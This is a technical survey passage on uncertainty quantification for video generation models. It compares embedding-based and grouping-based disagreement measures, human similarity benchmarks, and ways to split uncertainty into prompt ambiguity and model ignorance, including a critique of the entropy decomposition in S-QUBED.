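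This procedure is somewhat circular. Mei and colleagues chose the accuracy measure because it falls when prompts are vague, then used it to test an uncertainty score designed to rise when prompts are vague.

Measuring accuracy against a single real video also penalizes correct videos that differ from it. If the real video for "a cat doing something" shows a cat eating, a flawless video of a cat jumping gets a low accuracy. If a generator were perfect, the real video would be like one more sample, and the generated videos would on average be as similar to it as to each other. Prompts with more varied videos would then get lower accuracy, even though every video was right. S-QUBED measures spread with S3D and accuracy with CLIP, which should weaken this effect but not remove it. The negative correlation is therefore only limited evidence that the score detects errors.

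*Uncertainty-o*, which appeared in June 2025, measured a video generator's uncertainty from repeated samples in its test on VideoFusion. Mei and colleagues nevertheless call S-QUBED, published that October, the first work on quantifying the uncertainty of video models. S-QUBED does differ from Uncertainty-o in fitting a distribution to video embeddings. Two months after S-QUBED, *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* still counted only one existing method that directly addressed video.

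### The same statistic on text

No published test compares caption entropy and embedding entropy on the same videos, but a similar comparison exists for text, where entailment is a more established test of equivalence. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) fits a von Mises-Fisher distribution to the embeddings of ten answers to a question and uses 1/κ as the uncertainty score. Because the encoder and the number of answers are the same for every question in a test, the average cosine distance between answers would give the same AUROC. The experiment therefore in effect compares average cosine distance with semantic entropy.

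Chattopadhyay and colleagues used 300 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open (real search queries) and SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage). Each cell in the table gives the AUROC of directional concentration uncertainty, followed by that of semantic entropy.

| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61% / 71% | 56% / 67% | 68% / 72% |
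| SQuAD | 67% / 74% | 75% / 82% | 72% / 66% |
| NQ-Open | 61% / 62% | 63% / 58% | 75% / 67% |

Semantic entropy was better in six of the nine combinations, averaging 69% compared with 66%. The margins of error are 6 to 11 percentage points, so most individual differences could be due to chance, although semantic entropy was better for all three models on TriviaQA. The marking was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if its word-overlap score with the reference answer was above 0.1. Some wrong answers that shared a few words with the reference probably passed.

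The result was different for longer answers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues took 150 questions with pictures from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science dataset, and asked two models to state their choice, explain it and contrast it with the other options. With LLaVA 1.5, directional concentration uncertainty had an AUROC of 67%, compared with 51% for semantic entropy. With Gemma 3 4B, the scores were 56% and 52%, a difference well within the margins of error.

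Semantic entropy probably did badly here for the same reason it failed on answers that named Canberra and then added different details. Two explanations of the same choice rarely entail each other, so nearly every answer may form its own group. Embeddings are less sensitive to such differences. However, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder both to embed the answers and to match each answer to an option. Some of the embedding-based score's advantage could come from using the same encoder for the score and the marking.

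Videos resemble these long explanations more than short factual answers, because two videos of the same event always differ in many details. This is a reason to expect embeddings to work better than strict grouping for video, but only by analogy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say their method should work for any type of output with a good enough encoder, but they leave image generation to future work.

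### Cosines without the fit

Pallotta, Raoufi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Uncertainty as a Self-supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning*, leave out the fitted distribution and use the average cosine distance between videos directly. They also show how comparing pairs relates to forming groups. If a share p_k of a prompt's videos belongs to group k, the chance that two random videos belong to different groups is

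D = 1 − Σ p_k², summed over the groups.

An ideal similarity measure would give 1 to a pair of videos with the same content and 0 to any other pair. Its average over pairs would be 1 − D. The average cosine similarity is a graded version of this quantity, since cosine can also take values between 0 and 1.

D and semantic entropy usually agree, but they can disagree because entropy gives more weight to rare outcomes. If ten videos form groups of six, three and one, D is 0.54 and the entropy is 0.90 nats. If they form one group of seven and three groups of one, D falls to 0.48 while the entropy rises to 0.94 nats. The difference could matter for a generator that is usually right and fails in a different way each time.

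Pallotta and colleagues tested three generators newer than VideoFusion (Wan2.1, CogVideoX1.5 and Mochi 1), making three videos per prompt with each. They used 100 everyday prompts, such as "cheetah lying on the grass", and 100 prompts about surgery and microscopy that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote with similar length, style and detail. The specialized prompts generally produced more varied videos with all three generators and two different encoders. Franchi and colleagues found the opposite for images, where two pictures from a microscopy prompt were more alike, as measured by LPIPS, than two from an ordinary prompt. The two studies also used different generators and prompts, but the video result fits the suspicion that the LPIPS scores partly reflected the even patterns of microscope images.

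A second experiment used Cosmos-Predict2 to continue a video from a single image. Pallotta and colleagues first trained the model further on driving videos to make sure road scenes were familiar. The unfamiliar images came from four collections, showing underwater scenes, surgery, skin lesions and paintings. One score was the cosine distance between two videos made from the same image with different noise. Another, based on re-noising, was the average distance between a finished video and three restored versions of it. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from road scenes, averaged over the four collections, with the encoders V-JEPA 2.1 and VideoMAEv2.

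| Embedding | V-JEPA, two videos | V-JEPA, re-noising | VideoMAE, two videos | VideoMAE, re-noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.8% | 75.5% | 69.0% | 75.7% |
| After PCA | 70.3% | 70.5% | 63.1% | 67.9% |
| With a learned mask | 81.7% | 89.7% | 70.5% | 77.7% |

PCA lowered the AUROC in all four cases, so the directions with the most variation are not necessarily the most informative. This doesn't show that PCA harms S-QUBED, because S-QUBED applies it to text embeddings.

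The mask in the last row keeps some coordinates of the embedding and discards the rest. Pallotta and colleagues trained it on the videos from their 200 prompts so that videos from the same everyday prompt would have high similarity and videos from the same specialized prompt would have low similarity. For V-JEPA, it kept 329 of 1,024 coordinates. The training prompts included surgery and microscopy, so an improvement on surgical images is to be expected. But with V-JEPA and two videos, the mask also raised the AUROC from 78.4% to 86.8% on underwater scenes and from 63.1% to 71.3% on paintings.

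These tests measure whether an image is unfamiliar, not whether the resulting video is wrong. Road scenes may also vary less than the other material for reasons unrelated to training. Even so, the tests show how much the results depend on the embedding. Replacing the average cosine with a fitted entropy would leave every AUROC in the table for two videos unchanged, but choosing different coordinates of the same V-JEPA embedding raised the AUROC by ten points.

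## When do two videos mean the same thing?

Every measure of disagreement among samples depends on which differences we count. For short answers to factual questions, mutual entailment is a fairly good test of whether two answers mean the same thing, but there is no equally well-established test for video.

### Similarity is not equivalence

Semantic entropy requires every sample to belong to exactly one group, so "means the same as" must be symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A) as well as transitive.

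Similarity above a threshold is symmetric but not transitive, so the way clips are grouped can depend on their order. Suppose the embeddings of clips A, B and C point at 0°, 30° and 60°. With a threshold of 0.8, B matches both A and C (cosine 0.87), but A and C don't match each other (cosine 0.5). If a program compares each clip with the first member of every existing group, as the original text method does, the order B, A, C gives a single group and an entropy of zero. The order A, B, C gives a group of two and a group of one, with an entropy of 0.64 nats.

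One remedy is to group two outputs whenever a chain of matches connects them. *VideoHEDGE* (Gautam, Midoglu and colleagues, 2026) does this with text answers to questions about a video. One version links answers that entail each other and uses contradictions to block some merges. Another, which needs less compute, links answers with similar embeddings. The order of the answers no longer matters, but a chain can connect outputs that have little in common. For example, seven clips with embeddings spaced 30° apart would form one group, even though the first and last embeddings point in opposite directions.

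Gautam and colleagues choose the similarity threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones on a validation set. That makes sense for an error detector, but people might judge that the meaning changes at a very different level of similarity.

### One prompt, four changes

We can use a question to judge which differences between its answers matter, but a video prompt leaves most of the video open. Clips generated from the prompt "a man pours water into a glass and drinks" might differ in the actor, the order of the actions, the camera position or the physical outcome.

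If the prompt asks for a man, most users would accept either a young man or an old man, but a woman would be an error. An advertiser casting a campaign, however, may care more about the man's age than about anything else in the clip.

The prompt suggests that a man pours water from a jug into a glass and then drinks it. If he instead drinks a full glass and then refills it, he performs the same two actions, and many frames could be identical, but it still seems natural to call this a different event. A clip played backwards is a more extreme case, because it has exactly the same frames as the original but shows the water rising from the glass into the jug.

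Changing the camera from a wide shot to a close-up does not change the event. Few people other than film editors would treat the two clips as different material. But if the close-up leaves out the man's head, the viewer can't tell whether he drinks, so the choice of shot can affect whether a clip shows what the prompt asks for.

Two videos can also differ in their physical outcome. The water may land in the glass, miss it, or run through the bottom. In all three clips a man tips a jug and lifts a glass to his mouth, and a short caption may well be the same. This difference probably matters most for a robot that plans from predicted video, even though it changes only a small part of the picture.

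The entropy depends on which attributes matter to the person using the videos. Suppose sixteen clips cover every combination of two actors, two orders of events, two camera positions and two outcomes. Someone who cares only about the outcome would sort them into two groups of eight, which gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Someone who cares about both the outcome and the order would get four groups and 1.39 nats. If all four attributes matter, every clip is its own group and the entropy is 2.77 nats.

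Two clips could be defined as equivalent if both satisfy the prompt. All the correct clips would then fall into one group, whatever the man's age or the camera's position. But a program that applies this definition must already be able to recognize a correct clip, so it could report the share of correct clips, as PROBAR does for text, without comparing the samples with each other.

### Equal spread, opposite rankings

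Suppose ten videos form two groups of five, with a cosine of 0.9 between videos in the same group and 0.6 between videos in different groups. There are 20 pairs within groups and 25 between them, so the average cosine is (20 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.6)/45, or 0.733. In a second set of ten videos, every pair has a cosine of 0.733. Because the averages are equal, a von Mises-Fisher fit gives both sets the same concentration and entropy.

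Now group the videos by linking every pair whose cosine is above a threshold. The table gives the entropy over the groups, in nats.

| Threshold | Two groups of five | All pairs at 0.733 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.693 | 2.303 |
| 0.95 | 2.303 | 2.303 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the set with equal cosines splits into ten groups and looks far more uncertain than the clustered set. At 0.7, it forms a single group and looks perfectly certain. Changing only the threshold therefore reverses which set looks more uncertain. Failures of transitivity don't cause this reversal, because the matches form clean groups at all four thresholds.

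Kernel language entropy doesn't need a threshold. If its matrix holds the cosines divided by ten, the clustered set has eigenvalues of 0.76, 0.16 and eight of 0.01, which gives 0.87 nats. The other set has one eigenvalue of 0.76 and nine of about 0.027, which gives 1.08 nats, so the measure rates the set with equal cosines as more uncertain. However, this ranking assumes that the raw cosines are on the right scale, so one has to choose a scale instead of a threshold. Replacing every cosine above 0.7 with 1 and every other cosine with 0 again gives entropies of 0.693 for the clustered set and 0 for the other. A smooth but steep rescaling around 0.7 would also reverse the order.

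No single threshold will suit every encoder either. Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026), in *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, used the embedding model Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B to compare 990 clips with their reversed copies and found an average cosine similarity of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.8, water falling into a glass and water rising out of it would therefore count as the same event.

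### What people count as similar

Human judgments are an obvious place to look for the right scale. In *ConViS-Bench*, Liberatori, Conti and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate 610 pairs of real YouTube clips from 1 to 5 on five concepts: main action, main subjects, main objects, location and order of actions. After the researchers removed poor work, 147 annotators remained, and each pair had about six ratings per concept.

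The guidelines had to stipulate much of what counts as similar. A man and a boy score 3 for main subjects, while a man and a group of women score 1. An indoor and an outdoor soccer field score 2 for location. If a boy replaced the man in the pouring prompt, the two videos would score 3 for subjects and could still score 5 for action. None of the predefined concepts covers the camera or the physical outcome. Annotators could add concepts, most often point of view, but only about 5% of annotations included an added concept.

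A single score doesn't show how two videos differ, as two pairs of exercise videos from the benchmark illustrate. In one pair, people do nearly the same arm workout in completely different places. In the other, the same subjects do different exercises in the same place.

| Pair | Action | Subjects | Objects | Location | Order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same workout, different place | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
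| Same place, different exercise | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Liberatori and colleagues propose a weighted sum,

s(V₁, V₂) = Σ λᵢ s(V₁, V₂ | Cᵢ), with Σ λᵢ = 1,

where s(V₁, V₂ | Cᵢ) is the similarity of the two videos on concept Cᵢ and the weights λᵢ express what the user cares about. With equal weights both pairs score 3.8. With all the weight on location they score 1.0 and 5.0. The formula doesn't remove the choice of what matters, but at least the choice is visible.

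Individual annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.24 for main subjects to 0.36 for location. Averaging six ratings removes much of this noise. If we treat alpha as the correlation between two annotators, the average of six ratings has a reliability of roughly 0.7, and even a perfect measure of the underlying opinion would correlate with that average at only about 0.85.

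Automatic measures fall well short of that. The table gives each measure's Spearman rank correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 when the measure puts the pairs in the same order as people do. The average covers all five concepts. The figures for V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 come from Pallotta and colleagues, and those for concept weights come from *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026).

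| Comparison | Action | Location | Order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1-L embeddings | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| VideoMAEv2-B embeddings | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| DINOv2 embeddings, averaged over frames | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Captions from mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Each video against the other's caption | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Judge asked about each concept | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
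| Concept weights | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

DINOv2 does best on location among the embeddings, and captions do best on action, as one would expect from a picture encoder and a verbal summary. However, Liberatori and colleagues chose the pairs partly by DINOv2 similarity and partly by the similarity of text descriptions, which may have affected both methods' scores.

The concept weights come from a system called GRACE, which describes each video as a mixture of 2,139 words and compares the mixtures. The result depends on the vocabulary. The average correlation fell to 0.51 with 343 of the words and to 0.42 with 79.

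A measure can do fairly well on order of actions by recognizing the activity, because two videos of different activities also have different sequences. People's ratings for order and for main action have a correlation of 0.84. This probably explains why averaging DINOv2's frame embeddings, which destroys all information about order, still gives a correlation of 0.35 with the ratings for order. The ratings for location and main action have a correlation of only 0.34, so a single number that matched people perfectly on location would still be a poor guide to action.

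These were pairs of different real videos, whereas a generator's samples for one prompt usually share a subject and an action. A measure that can tell boxing from knitting may fail to rank ten versions of a man with a glass. The benchmark suggests that people find this hard too. When Liberatori and colleagues asked annotators to rank sets of four videos against a fifth, they left out order of actions because people found it much harder to agree on it across a set than within a pair. An added or missing step made the sequences difficult to line up. The same problem arises whenever an uncertainty measure compares a set of samples.

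People could instead make relative judgments. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision* (2025) showed people three short social videos at a time and asked them to pick the odd one out. The similarity of two videos is the share of trials showing both in which people picked the third. People don't have to interpret a rating scale, but they also can't answer that all three videos are the same. They would have to pick one even if the three were nearly identical, so the method ranks pairs by similarity but doesn't establish how similar two videos must be to count as equivalent.

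### Learning from a generator which differences matter

The mask that Pallotta and colleagues applied to video embeddings was an attempt to do without human ratings. During training, the mask M gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. For two videos with embeddings z₁ and z₂, training minimizes

(s − y)², where s = (1 + cos(M ⊙ z₁, M ⊙ z₂)) / 2,

and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Both videos in a pair always come from the same prompt. The target y is 1 if the prompt is an everyday one and 0 if it concerns surgery or microscopy. Two clips of "a chef holding and checking kitchen utensils" should therefore look alike after masking, and two clips of "skin closure with sutures" should not.

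The mask improved agreement with people on ConViS-Bench, which was not used in training. For V-JEPA 2.1-L, the average correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.35 with a mask that kept or dropped whole coordinates, and to 0.36 with one that gave them graded weights. A random mask of the same size lowered it to 0.30. For VideoMAEv2-B, the correlation rose only from 0.449 to 0.461, and a random mask reached 0.454, so the choice of coordinates accounts for less than 0.01 of the gain. Masks trained on videos from CogVideoX did slightly better for V-JEPA, at 0.38, but no better than a random mask for VideoMAEv2.

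The mask had a larger effect on the detection of unfamiliar images. It raised V-JEPA's AUROC from 71.8% to 81.7%, but VideoMAEv2's by only 1.5 points. Greater sensitivity to unfamiliar material evidently doesn't mean closer agreement with people, since masked V-JEPA is far better at the detection task but clearly worse at matching human ratings.

This evaluation may be circular. The labels assume that everyday prompts give consistent videos and specialized prompts give varied ones. The mask is trained on these labels to make videos from specialized prompts look varied, and it then scores higher on the detection test if it finds more variation in unfamiliar material. A rise in that AUROC therefore can't confirm the assumption.

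Some of the evidence isn't circular. Specialized prompts already gave more varied videos before any masking. The human ratings are also independent, though they support the mask mainly for V-JEPA. A control mask, trained to make videos from the same prompt similar and videos from different prompts dissimilar, reached an AUROC of only 74.4%, so the distinction between everyday and specialized prompts added something. But this control doesn't show whether the original mask found features of meaning or just features that vary in medical footage.

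Overlap between training and testing explains part of the gain. The mask raised the average AUROC by 11.7 points on surgery and magnified skin lesions, the two test collections closest to the training prompts, versus 8.2 points on underwater scenes and paintings. So most of the improvement carries over to other material, at least with this encoder. Training the mask on specialized prompts from an unrelated field, such as heavy industry, would be a cleaner test.

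The assumption could also fail for other generators. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) compares three ways of training a generator to work in a few steps. With one prompt and eight random seeds, its own method gave visibly more variety in pose, layout and composition than the other two. So training can change how much the samples vary for the same prompt. If a generator repeated one stock scene for every surgical prompt, the labels would be invalid.

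Even where the assumption holds, the labels treat all clips from one everyday prompt as having the same meaning, so any difference between them counts as irrelevant. That is reasonable for a difference like the color of a chef's apron. But if half of a generator's clips show water pouring through the bottom of the glass, training on those clips would train the mask to ignore the error.

### Four films of one painting

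An average can hide the pattern of disagreement, as it did for the two sets of ten videos. Roy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Uncertainty Quantification in Modern Art*, looked for such patterns in real output. They wrote captions for 250 modern artworks and had Wan2.1 generate four videos from each caption, without giving it the artwork.

Among seven uncertainty scores computed from only the videos and the caption, ten of the 21 pairs had a correlation above 0.8 in absolute value, and the highest was 1.00. Four scores ranked the artworks in almost the same way: the inverse concentration of a von Mises-Fisher fit, the average distance between videos, the variance of the embeddings and their distance from the center. This is expected from their algebra, because all four depend on the average cosine.

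Roy and colleagues go beyond the average by classifying each set of four videos as one tight group, a group of three and an outlier, two pairs, or four scattered videos. Their program chooses the grouping that minimizes the scatter within groups plus a penalty of 0.5 per group. The penalty acts as a threshold, since a higher penalty gives fewer groups.

Another score measures how much one video stands out from the rest. Each video has an average distance to the other three, and the score is the gap between the largest and second-largest of these averages. Suppose three videos lie 0.1 apart and a fourth lies 0.7 from each of them. The averages are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, so the gap is 0.4. If all four videos instead lie 0.4 apart, the average distance over all pairs is the same as before, but the gap is zero.

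On artificial sets with known patterns, the classification was right 98% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The gap identified sets with one outlier perfectly (AUROC 100%), while the von Mises-Fisher score got 35%, probably because scattered sets have a larger average distance than sets with a single outlier. The score designed to recognize two pairs got 49%, no better than guessing.

The patterns were much less reliable on the real videos. Roy and colleagues repeated the analysis with four encoders and compared the rankings. The mean rank correlation between encoders was 0.80 for the average distance but 0.23 for the outlier gap. An artwork may therefore seem to have one stray video under CLIP and none under DINOv2, so a curator who wants to discard the stray video would first have to choose an encoder.

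A vision-language model also described the subject, setting, action, style, mood, color and composition of each video, without access to the artwork. The von Mises-Fisher score had a correlation of 0.50 with the disagreement among these descriptions. The average distance alone explained 24% of the variation in disagreement, and adding the patterns to complete the profile did not increase that share. However, the model received only the middle frame of each video, and the embeddings were averages over frames. Neither the descriptions nor the embeddings included the order of events, so the correlation is evidence about how the videos look, not about what happens in them.

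None of the scores indicated whether the videos resembled the original artwork. Of the 153 artworks with high uncertainty, 97 (63%) had at least one video reasonably close to the original, compared with 60 of the 97 (62%) with low uncertainty. A user could therefore have inferred almost nothing about resemblance from agreement among the four videos. Resemblance is a demanding standard for a generator that has only a caption, though, because a video can follow the caption faithfully and look nothing like the painting.

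### What each test throws away

Every practical test of whether two videos mean the same thing first reduces each video to something simpler. The test then treats videos as the same if they differ only in what the reduction removes. The table compares the main ways to reduce a video.

| Test | What it compares | What it tends to lose | Consistent groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of frame embeddings | Overall appearance | Order, brief events | Only with an added grouping rule |
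| Video embedding | Appearance and some motion | Direction, fine contact | Only with an added grouping rule |
| Captions | Reported events | Setting, physical detail | If the text test is consistent |
| Video-language judge | Whatever its instructions name | Part of the order | Not guaranteed |
| Fixed questions | The answers | Everything nobody asked | Yes |

Averaging frame embeddings discards the order of the frames, so a clip and its reversed copy get identical vectors. So do clips of "pours, then drinks" and "drinks, then pours" if they contain the same frames. Brief events also barely affect the average. If the water runs through the glass in two of 24 frames, those frames contribute only a twelfth of the average.

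Encoders that process the whole video can do better, but how much better depends on their training. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) played clips backwards and checked whether a classifier on top of each encoder switched to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. They scored each encoder by taking the share of changed predictions that were for an opposite action and multiplying it by 1 − c, where c is the cosine between the original and reversed embeddings. V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and nine times as high as VideoPrism, an encoder trained partly by matching videos to text. V-JEPA was also better at recognizing pretended actions, such as pretending to pick something up, where the only clue may be that the hand never touches the object.

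V-JEPA 2.1-L is also the encoder whose raw cosines correlated at only 0.31 with human ratings. An embedding can contain a detail that a trained classifier finds easily but that hardly affects the angle between two vectors. The cosine can also stay high when the classifier fails. When Alrasheed and colleagues blanked out many small blocks of each video, VideoPrism's embeddings kept a cosine above 0.98 with the originals, but the classifier's accuracy at naming the action fell to 2.7%. Any reasonable cosine threshold would still count the damaged and intact videos as equivalent.

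Captions record whether a clip runs forwards or backwards better than video embeddings do. In tests by Oyama and colleagues, the embeddings of a clip and its reversed copy were 0.29 apart on average, while the embeddings of their descriptions were 0.67 apart. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.67 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.78, so a cosine threshold of 0.8 would merge the typical pair of videos and separate the typical pair of descriptions. Oyama and colleagues then trained the model to push a clip and its reversed copy apart, which raised the share of queries that ranked the right clip first from 55.5% to 63.2% when the search collection contained both. But every model they tested still scored below chance on a set of caption pairs that differ only in the order of events, because a model gets no credit if it prefers the same caption for both clips.

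A text test can use only the details that a caption mentions. Captions correlate weakly with location, which suggests that captioners often leave out the setting. Newer captioners are not always better. Peirone and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 for captions from Qwen3.5, compared with 0.43 for the older Qwen2.5-VL and 0.46 for mPLUG-Owl3.

A video-language judge can compare two videos directly and can be told which concept to compare. Of the judges that Liberatori and colleagues tested, all from 2025 or earlier, LLaVA-OV-7B did best. Its judgments had an average correlation of 0.52 with people's. For main action, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.32 when the judge was given one frame per video instead of 16, so a good part of its agreement with people came from what a single frame shows.

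Later models still use frame order only partly. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) shuffled the frames in a test of temporal understanding, which lowered a Qwen3-VL model's score from 0.711 to 0.553. Some of the model's information about order came from the written timestamps that accompany the frames. When the researchers shuffled the encoded frames but gave them correct timestamps, the score rose from 0.561 to 0.621. Training can make models use order more. In *ORDO* (2026), shuffling or reversing the frames lowered accuracy by about 9 points for ordinary models and by 24 to 30 points for models trained on frame order.

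A judge's pairwise verdicts may not sort videos into consistent groups. Liberatori and colleagues gave most of their judges the frames of one video followed by the frames of the other, so swapping the videos could change the score. Averaging the scores from both orders would make them symmetric, but ten samples would then need 90 runs instead of 45. The judgments might still not be transitive, since a judge could match video A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

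Fixed questions avoid this difficulty, as they do for images, because "has the same answers as" is always symmetric and transitive, even when some of the answers are wrong. *VARI* (2026) shows how such questions can work for video. A judge receives 24 frames in order and one simple statement about what the video should show, and marks the statement as satisfied, violated or uncertain. *VARI* sets its thresholds on 600 videos labeled by three people, so that at least 90% of the cases the system accepted matched the annotators' labels.

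For the pouring prompt, the statements could be that the water ends up in the glass and that the man drinks after he pours. These would catch two differences that an average of frame embeddings or a short caption could easily miss. The list has to stay short because six true-or-false statements allow 64 combinations of answers, enough to put each of ten clips in its own group over details the user would never notice. A robot engineer and an advertiser would also need different lists for the same ten clips.

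## Can the measures tell an unclear prompt from a model's ignorance?

Even a perfect test of whether two videos mean the same thing would show how much a generator's samples differ, but not why. The cause matters because a user can fix a vague prompt by rewriting it, but rewriting won't help a generator whose training data contained no lions. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on medical questions, reports that measures of total uncertainty work well when a question is clear and much worse when it is ambiguous. Some methods therefore try to divide the total into a part that comes from the prompt and a part that comes from missing knowledge.

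### Clarifying the prompt

One way to find the prompt's share is to clarify the prompt and see how much uncertainty disappears. Let l be the original prompt, Z a clarified version drawn at random, and V the output. If V depends on l only through Z, then

H(V | l) = H(V | Z) + I(V; Z | l).

H(V | l) is the entropy of the outputs from all the clarified versions together, and H(V | Z) is the average entropy of the outputs from a single version. The difference between them, I(V; Z | l), is the mutual information between the output and the clarification. It is never negative, and it is zero if every version leads to the same distribution of outputs.

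Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Georgia, and "Georgia" is equally likely to mean the country or the US state. The model always answers Tbilisi for the country, but for the state it is equally likely to answer Atlanta or Savannah. The three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so their entropy is 1.04 nats. If the prompt specifies which Georgia is meant, the entropy is 0 for the country and 0.69 for the state, an average of 0.35. The other 0.69 nats come from the ambiguity of "Georgia".

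*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this identity into a method. One language model writes the clarifications, and the model under test answers each one ten times. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, and the group sizes give the entropies. Hou and colleagues treat the mutual information as aleatoric uncertainty and the rest as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

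Hou and colleagues tested the aleatoric part on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions are ambiguous. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025), Walha, Gruber and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and added their own method, which uses the same identity but replaces the groups with embeddings and von Neumann entropy. The table gives the AUROC for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. The GPT-3.5 column comes from Hou and colleagues and the other two from Walha and colleagues.

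| Method | GPT-3.5 | Phi-4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 54.9% | 53.3% | 46.1% |
| Hou and colleagues | 71.7% | 63.5% | 59.5% |
| Walha and colleagues | – | 69.2% | 60.4% |
| Hou and colleagues, with the dataset's own clarifications | 89.8% | – | – |

Semantic entropy performed close to chance. It can't tell whether answers vary because the prompt is unclear or because the model doesn't know the answer. A model may also answer an ambiguous question the same way every time, which leaves no variation to measure. Clarifying the question makes the other readings explicit. The last row shows that the clarifier is the main weakness, because many ambiguities in AmbigQA are subtle and GPT-4, which wrote the clarifications, often missed them.

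On AmbigInst, a set of instructions with more obvious ambiguities, Hou and colleagues' method scored 81.3%, compared with 66.0% for semantic entropy. The dataset's 364 test cases come from only 25 instructions, each paired with about 15 inputs, so the result is less certain than it would be with 364 independent cases.

### The error in S-QUBED's total

S-QUBED applies the same idea to video, with fuller prompts in place of clarifications. But it adds h(V | Z), the average entropy of the videos from one fuller prompt, to h(Z | l), the entropy of the fuller prompts themselves. Mei and colleagues call this a standard decomposition of the entropy of the video and give a proof. The proof starts correctly, from

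h(V | l) = −∫ p(v | l) ln p(v | l) dv, where p(v | l) = ∫ p(v | z) p(z | l) dz.

The probability of a video is thus a sum over all the fuller prompts that could have led to it. The next line of the proof should take the logarithm of that sum. It takes the logarithm of each term instead:

−∫∫ p(v | z) p(z | l) ln[p(v | z) p(z | l)] dz dv.

This is the joint entropy of the video and the fuller prompt, no longer the entropy of the video alone. The remaining steps correctly split the logarithm of the product into two terms, giving h(V | Z) + h(Z | l).

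Suppose a prompt has two equally likely rewordings, "a cat leaps" and "a cat jumps", and each is equally likely to produce a video of a black cat or a tabby. Half the videos show a black cat and half show a tabby, so the entropy of the videos is −2 × 0.5 ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. The proof's version of the entropy counts a black cat from "leaps" and a black cat from "jumps" as separate outcomes, and likewise for the tabby. Each of the four outcomes has probability 0.25, so the result is −4 × 0.25 ln 0.25, or 1.386 nats, twice the true value.

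In general, the sum exceeds the entropy of the video by H(Z | V, l), the uncertainty about which fuller prompt the generator received that remains after seeing the video. For discrete outcomes, this excess is zero only if the fuller prompt can be determined from the video. The table compares three cases, each with two equally likely rewordings. Entropies are in nats.

| What the rewordings lead to | True entropy of V | H(V &#124; Z) | I(V; Z &#124; l) | H(Z &#124; l) | S-QUBED's sum |
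|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same two outcomes | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| One outcome each, different | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Two outcomes each, all different | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |

The error can change the ranking of prompts. The videos are equally varied in the first two rows, but the sum is twice as large in the first. The first and third rows have the same sum, although the videos in the third are twice as uncertain. S-QUBED itself uses differential entropies, which can make the excess negative, so the sum may be too low as well as too high.

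Adding the two terms is also a problem because one comes from text embeddings and the other from video embeddings, whereas every term in the correct identity describes the uncertainty of the video. The entropy of the fuller prompts doesn't depend on the video generator, so it can't show whether a difference in wording changes the video. Ten descriptions of a napping cat that differ only in calling the scene serene, tranquil or peaceful could raise this entropy without changing the videos.

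Both problems seem fixable with the videos that S-QUBED already generates. Walha and colleagues prove that a valid split exists for any concave measure of spread, meaning one for which a mixture of distributions never has less spread than those distributions have on average. The prompt's share is the spread of all the outputs together minus the average spread within each clarification. The entropy of a fitted von Mises-Fisher distribution is concave in this sense, because no other distribution with the same average vector has higher entropy. One could therefore fit a single distribution to all 100 videos and subtract the average entropy of the ten separate fits from the entropy of that distribution.

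Suppose two fuller prompts in three dimensions each have a concentration of 10, and hence an entropy of 0.54 nats. If their mean directions are at right angles, a single distribution fitted to all the videos has an entropy of 1.82 nats, and the difference of about 1.3 nats is attributed to the prompt. If the mean directions coincide, the difference is zero.

Small samples would bias this estimate upwards. If different videos have an average cosine similarity of 0.5, their average vector has a length of about 0.74 for ten videos and 0.71 for 100. The fits to ten videos would therefore have a lower entropy than the fit to all 100, even if the fuller prompt made no difference. Walha and colleagues tested their own version only on text, so it is not known how well any such repair works on video.

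### What the separate scores can detect

The two parts can still be useful despite the error in their total. A vague prompt probably allows more varied rewordings, and a generator that lacks a concept may well produce erratic videos even from a detailed prompt. In one of Mei and colleagues' examples of high epistemic uncertainty, the prompt asked for the "Behind the Gloves" logo, which the model didn't know.

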